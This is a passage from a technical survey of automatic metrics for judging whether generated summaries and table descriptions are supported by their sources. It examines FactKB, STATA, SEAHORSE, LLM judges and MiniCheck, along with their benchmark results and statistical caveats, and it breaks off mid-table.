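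On WebNLG, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with human ratings of meaning. An earlier study found 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, another word-overlap metric, but both need references. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 cases where the metric and the raters disagreed, and sided with the metric in 42, often because raters had marked down accurate but clumsy text.

On restaurant descriptions, the metric matched expert labels for 98% of one system's outputs but only 70% of descriptions written by people, which vary much more in wording. Recent language models also vary their wording, so the metric's accuracy on their outputs may be closer to 70% than 98%.

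Only the check for additions matters for attributability. Dušek and Kasner recommend dropping the check for omissions when a system may choose which facts to report. S2 and S5 could wrongly fail the check for additions, because the model did not classify "cheap" as a valid description of a price range below £20.

### How FactKB learns from a knowledge base

In *FactKB*, Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) set out to reduce the errors that faithfulness metrics make about entities and the relations between them. One example summary reports that a stone hit an elephant at a zoo in western France. According to the source article, the stone came from the elephant's enclosure and killed a girl in Rabat. FactCC gave the summary a score of 1.00 and DAE gave it 0.93. The team suspected that such metrics had seen too few entities in training, so they turned to a *knowledge base*, a database that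 stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity.

They started from RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, and trained it further on text made from YAGO, an encyclopedic knowledge base. Training hides some of the words, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. If *M* is the set of hidden positions and *w*ᵢ the word at position *i*, training minimises

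−Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | the visible words), summed over *i* in *M*

There are three ways of making the text, and each produces its own version of FactKB.

*Entity wiki* joins all the facts that the knowledge base links directly to one entity, and hides entities or relations at random. The published example says Johannes Kepler wrote *Astronomia nova* and hides the word for his profession, which the model should infer from the rest. The example also says Kepler was born in Italy, though he was born in what is now Germany, so the model can learn errors from its training text.

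*Evidence extraction* takes one triple, hides its last entity, and adds the opening paragraph of the first entity's Wikipedia article. The model has to use the paragraph to fill in the hidden entity. For example, given "Hillary Clinton, party affiliation" and a paragraph that calls her a member of the Democratic Party, it has to fill in the party. This task is meant to teach the model to look for evidence in a longer text.

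*Knowledge walk* moves from entity to entity, choosing a random neighbour at each step, and takes five steps in the main experiments. In a short example, the walk goes from the University of Edinburgh to Scotland, and then to a hidden place that is described as a continent. The model should link these facts to fill in "Europe".

These texts are small for language model training, between 2.7 and 12.2 million word pieces, and the extra training took about an hour and a half. Using much more text made the metric worse, possibly because the extra training began to erase what the model had learned before. Combining the three kinds of text did not clearly help.

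In the last step, *fine-tuning*, the model reads a summary followed by its article and learns from human labels to classify the summary as factual or non-factual. FactKB therefore needs no sentence pairs, questions or graphs to score a summary. It gave the elephant summary a score of 0.004.

### FactCollect and FRANK

The human labels come from FactCollect, which Ribeiro and colleagues assembled from four earlier rating studies. With duplicates removed, it has 9,567 labelled items, 600 of which are for testing. The articles come from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM) or from the BBC (XSum).

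About half of those labels come from FRANK, the dataset Pagnoni and colleagues used to study partial correlations. Three crowd workers judged each of its 4,942 summary sentences and chose a type of error for the faulty ones. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether a sentence was faulty was 0.58, and the majority verdict agreed closely with an expert's on a sample of 201 sentences (0.86). When Feng and colleagues tested FactKB on FRANK, they left FRANK's labels out of the training data.

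The table gives balanced accuracy on FactCollect's test items. FalseSum is an NLI model trained on machine-written false summaries.

| Metric | Human labels in training | All items | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | No | 76.0% | 69.0% | 55.9% |
| FactCC with labels added | Yes | 83.9% | 68.0% | 58.3% |
| FalseSum | No | 78.9% | 53.7% | 61.1% |
| FalseSum with labels added | Yes | 84.2% | 64.2% | 67.4% |
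| SummaC | No | 86.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |
| Plain RoBERTa | Yes | 76.1% | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| FactGraph, best version | Yes | 87.6% | 76.0% | 69.9% |
| FactKB, entity wiki | Yes | 89.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |

FactKB scores 89.3% on all items together but 77.3% on each half, CNN/DM and XSum. The gap arises because most CNN/DM items are supported and most XSum items are not. Suppose two halves are equal in size, with 80% of items supported in the first and 15% in the second. A rule that passes everything in the first half and nothing in the second would have a balanced accuracy of 83% overall, but 50% within each half. A metric can get some of the same benefit by recognising the BBC style of XSum summaries, so 77% is the better estimate of how well FactKB distinguishes supported from unsupported summaries within a dataset.

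The effect is even clearer for FactCC. Adding human labels raised its overall score by almost 8 points, but its score fell slightly on CNN/DM and rose by only 2.4 points on XSum. Most of the overall gain seems to come from learning which dataset's summaries are usually unfaithful.

FactKB's overall lead over FactGraph is also small for a test of this size. With 600 items, sampling error alone is roughly ±2.5 points on a score near 89%. Its lead on XSum is larger, at 7 points, but was measured on fewer items.

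On FRANK, Feng and colleagues report partial correlations. These are the Pearson figures:

| Metric | All summaries | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| FactCC with labels added | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| SummaC | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Plain RoBERTa | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| FactGraph | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| FactKB, knowledge walk | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

FactKB leads in every column, although FactGraph has the higher Spearman correlation on XSum (0.49 against 0.36). Different error rates can explain why FactKB's correlation drops from 0.57 on CNN/DM to 0.35 on XSum, since 92% of the XSum summaries contain errors and 43% of the CNN/DM ones do. Under the normal model used earlier, and treating the ratings as yes or no, both correlations correspond to an AUC of about 0.84. This conversion is rough, but it fits the equal balanced accuracies on the two halves of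 FactCollect. FactCC does worse on XSum even after accounting for error rates, as its drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.06 corresponds to a drop in AUC from about 0.71 to about 0.56.

### How much the knowledge adds

Comparing FactKB with plain RoBERTa shows whether the knowledge base helped, because both had the same starting point and the same human labels, but only FactKB was trained on YAGO. That training raised the correlation on FRANK from 0.35 to 0.47, about as much as human labels alone raised FactCC's (from 0.20 to 0.32). FactKB also beat several metrics that were not trained on human labels, but the labels could explain those gains.

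FactKB's 13-point gain over plain RoBERTa on FactCollect probably overstates the effect of the knowledge base. Plain RoBERTa matches FactGraph on FRANK but trails it by more than 11 points on FactCollect, and other models of similar size also did much better than plain RoBERTa with the FactCollect labels. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the graphs from FactGraph, the text-only model scored 88.4% on a separate set of 300 items, compared with 91.2% for the full model. If its score fell as much on the test items as the full model's did, it would score about 84% or 85% there. The text-only model may have had extra training on manufactured errors, as FactCC did. Training on the knowledge base could therefore add about 5 points more than training on such errors, even if it adds 13 points over no extra training.

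It is also unclear whether the facts themselves matter. Feng and colleagues repeated the knowledge walk training with other knowledge bases. RoBERTa reached 89.1% with YAGO, 88.4% with the medical knowledge base UMLS, and 87.4% with Atomic, which covers everyday causes and effects. Neither UMLS nor Atomic contains much about the people and places in the news. Perhaps the model benefits mainly from practice in working out a missing word from surrounding facts, whatever the facts are about.

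Another test used three datasets of science and health claims that people or search tools had matched with evidence. FactKB had not been trained on labels from this field.

| Metric | CovidFact | HealthVer | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 57.6% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Plain RoBERTa | 59.0% | 55.0% | 58.1% |
| FactKB, lowest to highest version | 63.7–64.8% | 58.5–60.1% | 61.4–63.1% |

FactKB still outperforms plain RoBERTa by 3 to 6 points. But its balanced accuracy of around 60% is not much better than guessing, and is too low to rely on for filtering medical text. The claims come from sources such as an online forum and citations in research papers, so the results are also little evidence of how well FactKB would work on machine-written summaries.

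### Statements that are true but unsupported

A faithfulness metric trained on facts about the world might rely on those facts instead of the source. For example, if it has learned that Michael Dahlquist played in Silkworm, it might accept an output that says so even when the source doesn't mention the band. Evidence extraction could encourage this because it picks a triple at random and doesn't check that the Wikipedia paragraph contains the missing entity. When the paragraph lacks it, the model can succeed only by using prior knowledge or guessing, whereas a faithfulness metric should rely on the source.

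Fine-tuning has the opposite effect, because the human labels in FRANK count information from outside the article as an error. The strength of this effect depends on how often the added information was true. Laban and colleagues cite evidence that summarisers of the period were mostly inaccurate when they added material. A model trained on such examples could classify most of them correctly by rejecting false claims, without learning to reject claims that are true but unsupported. But Li and colleagues reviewed research that found more than half of unsupported entities were correct.

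The results with UMLS and Atomic weaken the objection somewhat. If FactKB's gains don't depend on having learned facts about people in the news, it may not use such facts much when it scores a summary. The problem is also unlikely to affect S4, because YAGO records birthplaces and memberships rather than the causes of differences in land ownership. A summary that adds a true birthplace or employer missing from the source would be a harder test.

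Other kinds of metric do seem to have this problem. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* found that a metric based on prompting ChatGPT probably relied more on the model's own knowledge than on the source.

FactKB's published tests cannot settle this question. HealthVer and SciFact originally had a third label for claims with insufficient evidence, but Feng and colleagues removed those claims because FactKB has only two labels. Under the AIS rules, those claims would count as not attributable. They are also the claims that a metric that has memorised many facts would be most likely to misjudge.

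The analysis by type of error leaves the same gap. FRANK divides errors into three categories:

- *semantic frame errors*, such as the wrong person, action, time or place
- *discourse errors*, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or steps in the wrong order
- *content verifiability errors*, which are statements from outside the article and sentences too ungrammatical to check

To see how well a metric detects a category of error, Pagnoni and colleagues leave out the errors in that category and recompute the correlation. If the correlation falls, the metric was detecting them. By this measure, FactKB improved most on semantic frame errors, the category S3 belongs to, and matched or slightly beat earlier metrics on the other two categories.

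S4 would fall into the third category, but so would a string of nonsense, so a metric could do well there by detecting bad grammar. FRANK's categories also do not separate true additions from false ones. Feng and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would take faithful summaries, add true facts that the article omits, and compare FactKB's scores when those facts are in YAGO with its scores when they are not.

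### Limits and later use

FactKB gives the whole summary one score, without showing which part is wrong. Feng and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for accuracy and ease of use, and note that some earlier methods, including that of Kryściński and colleagues, can locate errors. FactKB also has to shorten long articles, because RoBERTa can process at most 512 word pieces at a time, so it misses any support in the part that is left out. SummaC avoids this problem by comparing pairs of sentences. FactKB's performance on text outside news and science is largely unknown, and Haussmann found a correlation of only 0.22 on TaTA's English tables.

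The summaries labelled in FRANK also come from old systems, built between 2015 and 2020, and many of their errors are crude. Pagnoni and colleagues found that, even among these systems, entailment metrics agreed less with raters on CNN/DM summaries by pretrained models, the better systems of the time, than on those by older models.

Researchers still use FactKB, but mostly to score systems, without checking it against human ratings again. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) reports FactKB and four other metrics in tests of a new summarisation method. On the FaithBench benchmark, the method raised the FactKB score from 97.3 to 99.9, FactCC from 80.1 to 89.3, and AlignScore from 88.9 to 93.9. AlignScore is a later entailment model that, according to *FaithLens* (2025), was trained on 4.7 million examples of NLI, question answering, fact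 verification and summarisation.

The method improved scores on all the metrics, but FactKB scores were already near 100 and could barely rise. Either nearly all the summaries were faithful or FactKB misses errors that the other metrics catch, and only human ratings could show which. FactKB detects the errors of older summarisers well, but a score near 100 for a newer system may mean only that the system no longer makes those errors.

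Newer metrics have not removed the need for human ratings. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets of summaries and answers. The metrics were inconsistent with one another and often gave inaccurate estimates of systems' overall performance. Godbole and Jia advise users to check a metric by hand on their own kind of text before relying on it.

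FRANK remains a common test. *Triple-based Factual Correctness Evaluation of AI-Generated Summaries* (2025) extracts several sets of fact triples from each text and measures how much the summary's triples overlap with the article's. Choosing the best set gave higher correlations with human ratings on FRANK than leading metrics did, but averaging over the sets gave lower ones. The higher correlations are useful in practice only if a user can tell which set is best without seeing the human ratings.

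## Metrics trained on human ratings: STATA and SEAHORSE

FactKB learned from human labels on news summaries, so its weak correlation with ratings of TaTA's tables is unsurprising. An obvious remedy is to train a metric on ratings of the kind of text it will score. Such a metric can learn rules that a general entailment model would miss, such as TaTA's allowance for slight rounding, but it can also learn any other pattern that happens to predict the ratings.

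### How ratings become a score

Gehrmann and colleagues built TaTA from charts in 71 reports by the Demographic and Health Surveys Program. Annotators copied the charts and the sentences about them into spreadsheets, and professional translators supplied the missing language versions. The development and test sets each have about 95 tables per language, in eight languages.

For each of these tables, raters judged one reference and three system outputs, which gave about 3,000 rated texts per set. The three systems were mT5-Small, with 300 million parameters, a version of mT5 of the same size with extra training text in African languages, and mT5-XXL, with 13 billion parameters. The team trained its metric, STATA (Statistical Assessment of Table-to-Text in African languages), on the development ratings and tested it on the test ratings, so no table appears in both.

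STATA is itself a fine-tuned mT5-XXL. The main version works without references:

1. Write the table as a line of text: title, unit of measure, and one bracket per cell, such as "(Women, Own a home alone or jointly, 18)".
2. Add the output to be scored.
3. Label the pair 1 if the rating was U+A, and 0 otherwise.
4. Reserve one token of the model's vocabulary, and train the model until the number it computes for that token is close to the label.
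5. To score a new output, compute the number for the same token and convert it into a probability.

If *z*ᵢ is the number for text *i* and *y*ᵢ its label, training minimises

√[(1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²]

For texts that the model cannot distinguish, the best *z* is roughly the share that raters accepted, so *z* estimates the chance that a rater would accept a text.

The conversion in step 5 distorts this scale. In the 2025 replication by Haussmann, the score is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which turns a *z* of 0 into 0.50 and a *z* of 1 into 0.73. A perfect metric would return only those two values, and Haussmann's scores run from about 0.49 to 0.72. Gehrmann and colleagues seem to have reported *z* itself, which is on a different scale, because a few of their average scores are slightly negative and a probability can't be.

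STATA's scores for the five test sentences can't be predicted from a formula, because they depend on what it learned from 3,000 ratings. Its input does contain the information needed to check S3, since each bracket keeps a number next to its group. Comparisons like the one in S2 are common among the sentences that raters accepted, so the wording of S2 probably raises its score, but it would equally help a false version with "men" and "women" swapped. Some references, like S4, add explanations that the table lacks, and raters rejected them, so STATA could have learned to do the same. Survey reports also use fractions like the one in S5.

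*SEAHORSE* applies the same idea to summaries, with many more ratings. Its 96,645 rated summaries of news stories and how-to guides come from people and from eight versions of the language models T5, mT5 and PaLM. For each of the six questions that raters answered, the team trained a separate mT5-XXL model to take an article and a summary and return "0" or "1". The team used the 88,280 summaries left after removing repeat ratings and answers other than "Yes" and "No".

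The training articles come from the validation splits of the original datasets, and the test articles come from the test splits. Developers use such a metric to tune their systems, so if it had been trained on ratings of the test articles, tuning with it would amount to tuning on the test set.

In one published example, an article about a dinosaur skeleton opens by saying that somebody bought it *for* a Danish museum, and only later makes clear that the museum was the buyer. The summary says that the museum bought it. The rater accepted this, and the summary scored 0.85 on the attribution metric, although its ROUGE score against the article was in the lowest tenth. Another summary, of an article on how not to cry at a funeral, begins "Make your face feel emotional", which the article does not support. It scored 0.15 on the attribution metric, but its ROUGE score was in the top fifth.

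### The comparison on TaTA

Gehrmann and colleagues correlated STATA and several existing metrics with the U+A ratings of individual outputs. BLEURT is a trained model that scores how close an output is in meaning to a reference, while chrF counts the sequences of up to six characters that the two share.

| Metric | Compares the output with | Pearson correlation with U+A |
|---|---|---|
| Table F1 | table | 0.05 |
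| BLEURT | references | 0.12 |
| ROUGE, best version | references | 0.13 |
| chrF | references | 0.16 |
| STATA | references | 0.53 |
| STATA | table and references | 0.61 |
| STATA | table | 0.66 |

The best existing metric, chrF, is hardly better than the rest. An output that copied TaTA's reference about men and home ownership but changed the 40% at the end to 18% would have only two wrong characters out of more than 80. The existing metrics did little better at predicting only whether a sentence was understandable, which should be easier. BLEURT had a correlation of 0.22, and no other metric had more than 0.13.

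Adding references lowered STATA's correlation from 0.66 to 0.61. When the table is available to check against, references mostly add text that can mislead the model. Whether a sentence agrees with a reference is weak evidence of whether the table supports it, because raters rejected nearly half of the references they judged, and a correct sentence may describe cells that none of the three references shown to the model mentions. A model could in principle learn to ignore unhelpful references, but STATA had only about 3,000 examples to learn from.

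The version given only references still reached 0.53, far above BLEURT or chrF. Without the table, it could check a number only if a reference repeated it. It may have learned mainly to recognise garbled sentences, which doesn't require the source.

STATA is well ahead of the older metrics but probably well behind a trained rater. Gehrmann and colleagues describe its correlation, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.91, as on a par with the agreement between the raters and their own labels. That agreement was an F1 score of 0.90 to 0.91, which is much harder to reach here than an AUC of 0.91 because raters accepted only about 26% of the texts. Under the normal model used earlier, a metric with an AUC of 0.91 would have an F1 score of about 0.73 on such data, even with the best possible cut-off.

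### How large the model has to be

STATA's correlation was only 0.21 when it was trained from mT5-base instead of mT5-XXL, and Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that a large model is necessary. Haussmann, who lacked the computing power for mT5-XXL, got 0.59 from mT5-Large (1.2 billion parameters) and 0.23 from mT5-Small. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come between mT5-base and mT5-Large.

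Haussmann's test was easier in one respect, though, because he pooled the development and test ratings and split them at random, with 80% for training and 10% for testing. A table can have 32 rated texts, four in each of eight languages, so the training data included about 25 other texts on the same table as a typical test item. His model also had about 4,900 training examples, compared with about 3,000 for the original. The drop from 0.66 to 0.59 could therefore understate how much worse the smaller model performs.

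Size mattered much less for *SEAHORSE*. Its attribution metric had a correlation of 0.55 when trained from mT5-Large and 0.59 when trained from mT5-XXL. A smaller model may learn from tens of thousands of ratings what only a large one can learn from a few thousand. Tables of numbers may also be harder to check than news articles. Neither study varied the number of ratings to separate the two explanations.

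### SEAHORSE on its own test set

The *SEAHORSE* team compared its attribution metric with a multilingual NLI model. Both start from mT5-XXL, so the comparison shows what the ratings contribute.

| Metric | Pearson | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE against the article | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Multilingual NLI model | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| *SEAHORSE*, from mT5-Large | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| *SEAHORSE*, from mT5-XXL | 0.59 | 0.85 |

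The trained metric's correlation of 0.59 is close to the ceiling of about 0.69 set by disagreement among raters. If those disagreements are random, its correlation with the average verdict of many raters would be about 0.59/0.69 = 0.86, and the NLI model's would be about 0.63. This correction favors the trained metric. If most raters share a habit, such as accepting vague summaries too readily, their average verdict will reflect it even though the correction treats that verdict as the truth. The trained metric can learn the habit from the raters' answers, which were not used to train the NLI model.

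The metric also had the advantage of being tested on material similar to its training data. The test articles were new, but they came from the same four datasets, and the same nine kinds of writer had summarised them. Tests on other tasks and languages are needed to show how much of the metric's lead over the NLI model remains without this advantage.

The metric for comprehensibility, one of the other five questions, has a lower correlation (0.52) than the attribution metric but a higher AUC (0.90), because raters found nearly all the summaries comprehensible.

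### What the correlation of 0.66 rests on

A U+A label of 0 can mean that a sentence contradicts its table or that it makes no sense. The second case is more common on TaTA, as the acceptance rates for each kind of text show. These rates are averages over eight languages, calculated from the rates that Gehrmann and colleagues published.

| Written by | Understandable | Understandable and attributable |
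|---|---|---|
| mT5-Small | 18% | 3% |
| mT5-Small with extra African-language text | 26% | 4% |
| mT5-XXL | 74% | 44% |
| People (references) | 85% | 53% |

If the four kinds of text count equally, about two thirds of the 0 labels went to sentences that raters could not understand. A detector that recognised these sentences perfectly, without using the table, would have a correlation of 0.58 with U+A and an AUC of 0.83. A predictor that scored each text only by its writer's acceptance rate would reach 0.51 and 0.81. STATA's 0.66 and 0.91 beat both, but by much smaller margins than they beat chrF. The correlation of 0.21 from mT5-base is well below both baselines, so that model had evidently not even learned to recognise incomprehensible sentences.

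The published figures also limit how bad STATA can be at the task that matters, which is separating supported sentences from clear but unsupported ones. AUC averages over all pairs of an accepted and a rejected text, so

AUC = ⅔ × *A*₁ + ⅓ × *A*₂

where *A*₁ is the AUC against sentences that make no sense, and *A*₂ the AUC against sentences that are clear but unsupported. If STATA got every pair of the first kind right, *A*₁ would be 1, and an overall AUC of 0.91 would leave 0.73 for *A*₂. If it were equally good at both, *A*₂ would be 0.91. Nonsense is presumably easier to detect, so the true value should lie somewhere between. STATA must therefore be checking something beyond fluency, but an AUC of 0.73 would be mediocre and one of 0.91 very good.

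Pooling weak and strong systems raises the same doubt. In about 61% of the pairs used to compute the AUC, the accepted text is by mT5-XXL or a person and the rejected text is by one of the two small models. By the same reasoning as before, the AUC on only the texts by mT5-XXL and people could be as low as 0.72. Gehrmann and colleagues do not report the correlation within each system, which would resolve this doubt, but they released the ratings, so anyone with a trained copy of the metric can compute it.

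STATA's average scores can also be compared with the raters' acceptance rates. Raters accepted 44% of the outputs from mT5-XXL. The team trained that model in four ways on all the languages together, and STATA's average for the four versions ranges from 0.55 to 0.61, so it was at least 11 percentage points too high whichever version the raters saw. For the small models, its averages lie between 0.00 and 0.11, much closer to the raters' 3% and 4%. One would expect this pattern from a metric that detects nonsense well but misses some errors in fluent sentences.

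Another weakness is that STATA's training and test outputs come from the same three models. STATA could have learned the typical mistakes of these models, and a new model may make different ones. The published results don't show how much this matters, because Gehrmann and colleagues never tested STATA on a model they had left out of its training. Such a metric is meant to score new systems, though, and they used STATA to compare models trained on a single language, whose outputs no rater had judged. They concluded from the scores that Swahili was the best language to train on.

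*SEAHORSE* also uses the same systems for training and testing, but the other two problems are smaller there. Raters who could not understand a summary were not asked about attribution, so fluency should affect the label less. The nine kinds of writer differ less, with acceptance rates from 27% to 71%, and a predictor based on the writer alone would have a correlation of only about 0.29.

A more direct test would take sentences that raters accepted and swap two numbers in each, which is the error in S3. This would change the support without changing the writer or the fluency. Neither study reports such a test.

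### Reading a rise from 0.513 to 0.523

Haussmann used his version of STATA to test whether planning makes table descriptions more attributable. A model trained to plan writes a series of short answers and questions before it writes the description. For example, a plan might contain "6.8" and a question about how many children a group of women would like. Such plans had made summaries more faithful in earlier work. To build the training plans, Haussmann used one model to split each reference into simple statements and another to write questions about them. He then discarded any question or answer with a number that was not in the table.

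These are the results for mT5-Small, trained and tested on English:

| | STATA | FactKB | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without plans | 0.513 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| With plans | 0.523 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Haussmann concludes that plans improve attributability in English. He rightly argues that a rise of 0.1 is large because STATA's scores span a narrow range, but the actual rise is 0.01, or about 4% of the range he observed. Undoing the conversion to probabilities turns 0.513 into a *z* of about 0.05 and 0.523 into about 0.09. Taken literally, these values mean that the plans raised the share of acceptable descriptions from 5% to 9%. That would be a real improvement on a very low base, if the scores could be trusted to that precision.

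The rest of the study gives reasons to doubt that they can. Haussmann also trained mT5-Small and mT5-Large on all the languages together, with and without translated plans, and scored each language separately. With plans, the score rose by more than 0.01 in two of the 16 comparisons and fell by more than 0.01 in eight. For English, the plans lowered mT5-Small's score from 0.551 to 0.529 and raised mT5-Large's from 0.538 to 0.549. Haussmann calls these results noisy, and the English-only comparison uses a test set of the same size, about 100 tables.

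FactKB's rise suggests the same conclusion, but its correlation with the ratings of English outputs was only 0.22, and both metrics may reflect something other than support. The fall in chrF and BLEU is weak evidence because these metrics correlate poorly with the ratings.

The outputs also do not clearly show that the plans worked as intended. The descriptions shared much less wording with their plans than those in the training data did (a chrF of 0.39 against 0.61). In one published example, the model without a plan wrote a sentence with no data in it, while the model with a plan invented its figures. In another, the plan contained the correct figure, 88% for 2003, but the description left it out.

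More basically, nobody has validated STATA on outputs like these. When Gehrmann and colleagues had people rate English descriptions by an mT5-Small model, only about 1% were both understandable and attributable. With so few acceptable sentences, we cannot tell from the ratings whether STATA scores them higher than the rest. Its overall correlation of 0.59 comes from data that also include much better texts. If STATA scores rise among outputs that nearly all fail, more of the outputs may be supported, or the failures may only read more smoothly.

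To support the claim, raters would have to judge both models' outputs for the same tables, without knowing which model wrote which, and answer separately whether each sentence is understandable and whether it is attributable. Detecting a rise from 5% to 9% with 80% probability would take about 630 rated outputs per model, several times the number of tables in the English test set. Haussmann had no means of running a human evaluation, and recommends repeating the experiment on a larger English dataset such as ToTTo. Each model would also have to be trained several times, because two single runs can differ by chance. Using STATA scores alongside the human judgements could reduce the number of ratings needed, but only by about a third, even if the correlation of 0.59 held for these outputs.

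## Language models as judges, and small checkers trained from them

STATA and the *SEAHORSE* metrics need thousands of human ratings for training. A large language model used as a *judge* can score an output without any, because the prompt can state the scoring rule. Judges cost far more to run than the entailment classifiers, so some teams have used large models to generate training data for small checkers.

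### What a judge is asked

A judge usually receives the source, the output and a question close to the "according to" test. *ThinknCheck* (2026) generates training examples for a small checker by giving a model a document and a claim and asking whether the document entails the claim, "only using the facts in the document". The model writes its reasoning, then a one-word answer, YES or NO. The prompt also includes a statement that the model has access to a wealth of information, even though the model is supposed to ignore anything outside the document.

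Other prompts ask for a grade. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), judges scored sentences from 1 to 5 against the facts they were generated from, and named any fact that the text got wrong. A grade separates a small error from complete invention, but AIS raters only accept or reject, so somebody has to decide whether a 3 for S4 (fewer women own land "because of inheritance law") is a pass. *Decision models*, which several companies released in 2026, return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, so they need a cut-off too.

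The judge can assess the whole output at once, or one sentence, claim or word at a time. Onderková and colleagues asked their judge to identify the faulty words, in a prompt that followed their human annotators' instructions as closely as possible.

### How MiniCheck makes its training data

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small checkers trained partly on examples written by GPT-4. FactCC had made false sentences by altering true ones. MiniCheck mostly leaves the claim alone and removes its support from the document. One of its two methods starts from a claim written by a person:

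1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all these sentences without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the sentences left out. A document counts as unsupporting if GPT-4 confirms that the fact no longer follows from the other sentence in its pair and the claim's other facts.
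5. The team merges the facts into shorter claims and pairs them with both kinds of document.

For the fact that men are more likely than women to own a home, the two sentences could be "40% of men own a home" and "18% of women own a home". A document with both sentences supports the fact, but a document with only one does not. To get both labels right, the checker has to combine the two sentences, as S2 ("more than twice as likely") requires. Step 5 also produces claims that one document supports and a nearly identical document does not, so the checker can't succeed by judging the claim's wording alone.

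The other method starts from a real document, because generated documents may differ from the ones the checker will be used on. The team cuts the document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in a sentence. They then delete one sentence at a time from each part and check which facts in its summary the remaining text still supports. They also check each summary against the other two parts, which cover the same topic and may support some of it.

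The two methods gave about 14,000 examples. The best checker, a 770-million-parameter version of the language model Flan-T5, also learned from 21,000 examples in the NLI dataset ANLI. Earlier models had got these examples wrong, which is why they were chosen. Removing evidence produces claims that lack support, like S4, but seldom produces contradictions like the swapped numbers in S3, so the checker must have learned about contradictions mainly from ANLI.

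### LLM-AggreFact in 2024

The team tested the checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they built by combining ten datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It covers summaries of news, interviews and meetings; answers from chatbots and search engines; and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the ten. This avoids the inflation in FactKB's pooled score.

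MiniCheck scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, 70.4% for AlignScore and 67.9% for the simpler version of SummaC. MiniCheck's Flan-T5 model scored 61.4% when trained on all of ANLI without the new data, so the choice of training examples mattered a great deal. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting claims into atomic facts before checking them raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and doubled the cost of using it, while MiniCheck's score fell by 1.4 points. Most of the claims were already single sentences, and both models could apparently check two to four facts at once.

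Later checkers kept the general approach but changed the training data. According to *InFi-Check* (2026), FactCG uses knowledge graphs to build its examples, and ClearCheck trains on several tasks at once. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was trained on data written by Llama-3.1-405B. It led the LLM-AggreFact benchmark when the benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* described it, and Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives its score as 77.4%.

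### The standings in November 2026

Decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard on 15 November 2026. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compare these models with a system their own company sells, which questions up to three commercial models about the parts of a claim and combines their answers by a fixed rule. The leaderboard now has an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, so the table also gives averages over the original ten.

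| System | All 11 datasets | Original 10 | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (2024) | – | 74.7% | 69.9% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | – | 75.3% | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 77.9% | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 78.2% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 78.4% | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 78.7% | 76.5% | 60.0% |

The top scores are too close to rank reliably. GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which overlaps with the interval of 77.6% to 79.6% that *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports for Jev.

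On the original ten datasets, the best score has risen by only about 3 points since GPT-4, although language models have improved greatly in other ways. Scores on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, have hardly changed. GauntletScore accepted 60.5% of the supported claims in ExpertQA and caught 59.5% of the unsupported ones, which is not much better than guessing. Models of very different ability all score about 60% on this dataset, which gives some reason to doubt the labels. The experts may have relied on knowledge that the attached documents don't contain, or they may have judged support by different standards.

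*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined this problem in data on hallucination, the usual term for unsupported content. Where language models' verdicts differed from the original human labels, human reviewers mostly agreed with the models' verdicts. But the reviewers could see the models' reasons and the words the models had marked, which the paper found can sway a decision. A fairer test would show reviewers both verdicts with equally detailed reasons, and hide which came from a person.

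Judges with similar scores can also make very different errors. Hobbs and Hinson ran a decision model and a general frontier model on the same 2,992 claims. The decision model accepted 89.5% of the supported claims and caught 67.8% of the unsupported ones, while the frontier model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%, so their balanced accuracies are within a point of each other. At these rates, among 1,000 outputs with 100 failures, the decision model would miss about 32 failures and wrongly flag about 95 good outputs, whereas the frontier model would miss about 20 and wrongly flag about 183.

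### DocScope and Cohen's kappa

Studies of judges often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the agreement between two sets of labels for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two sets of labels agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if they were independent and each kept its own label rates. Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

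Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, compared five judges with human labels of factual consistency:

| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.908 | 0.768 |
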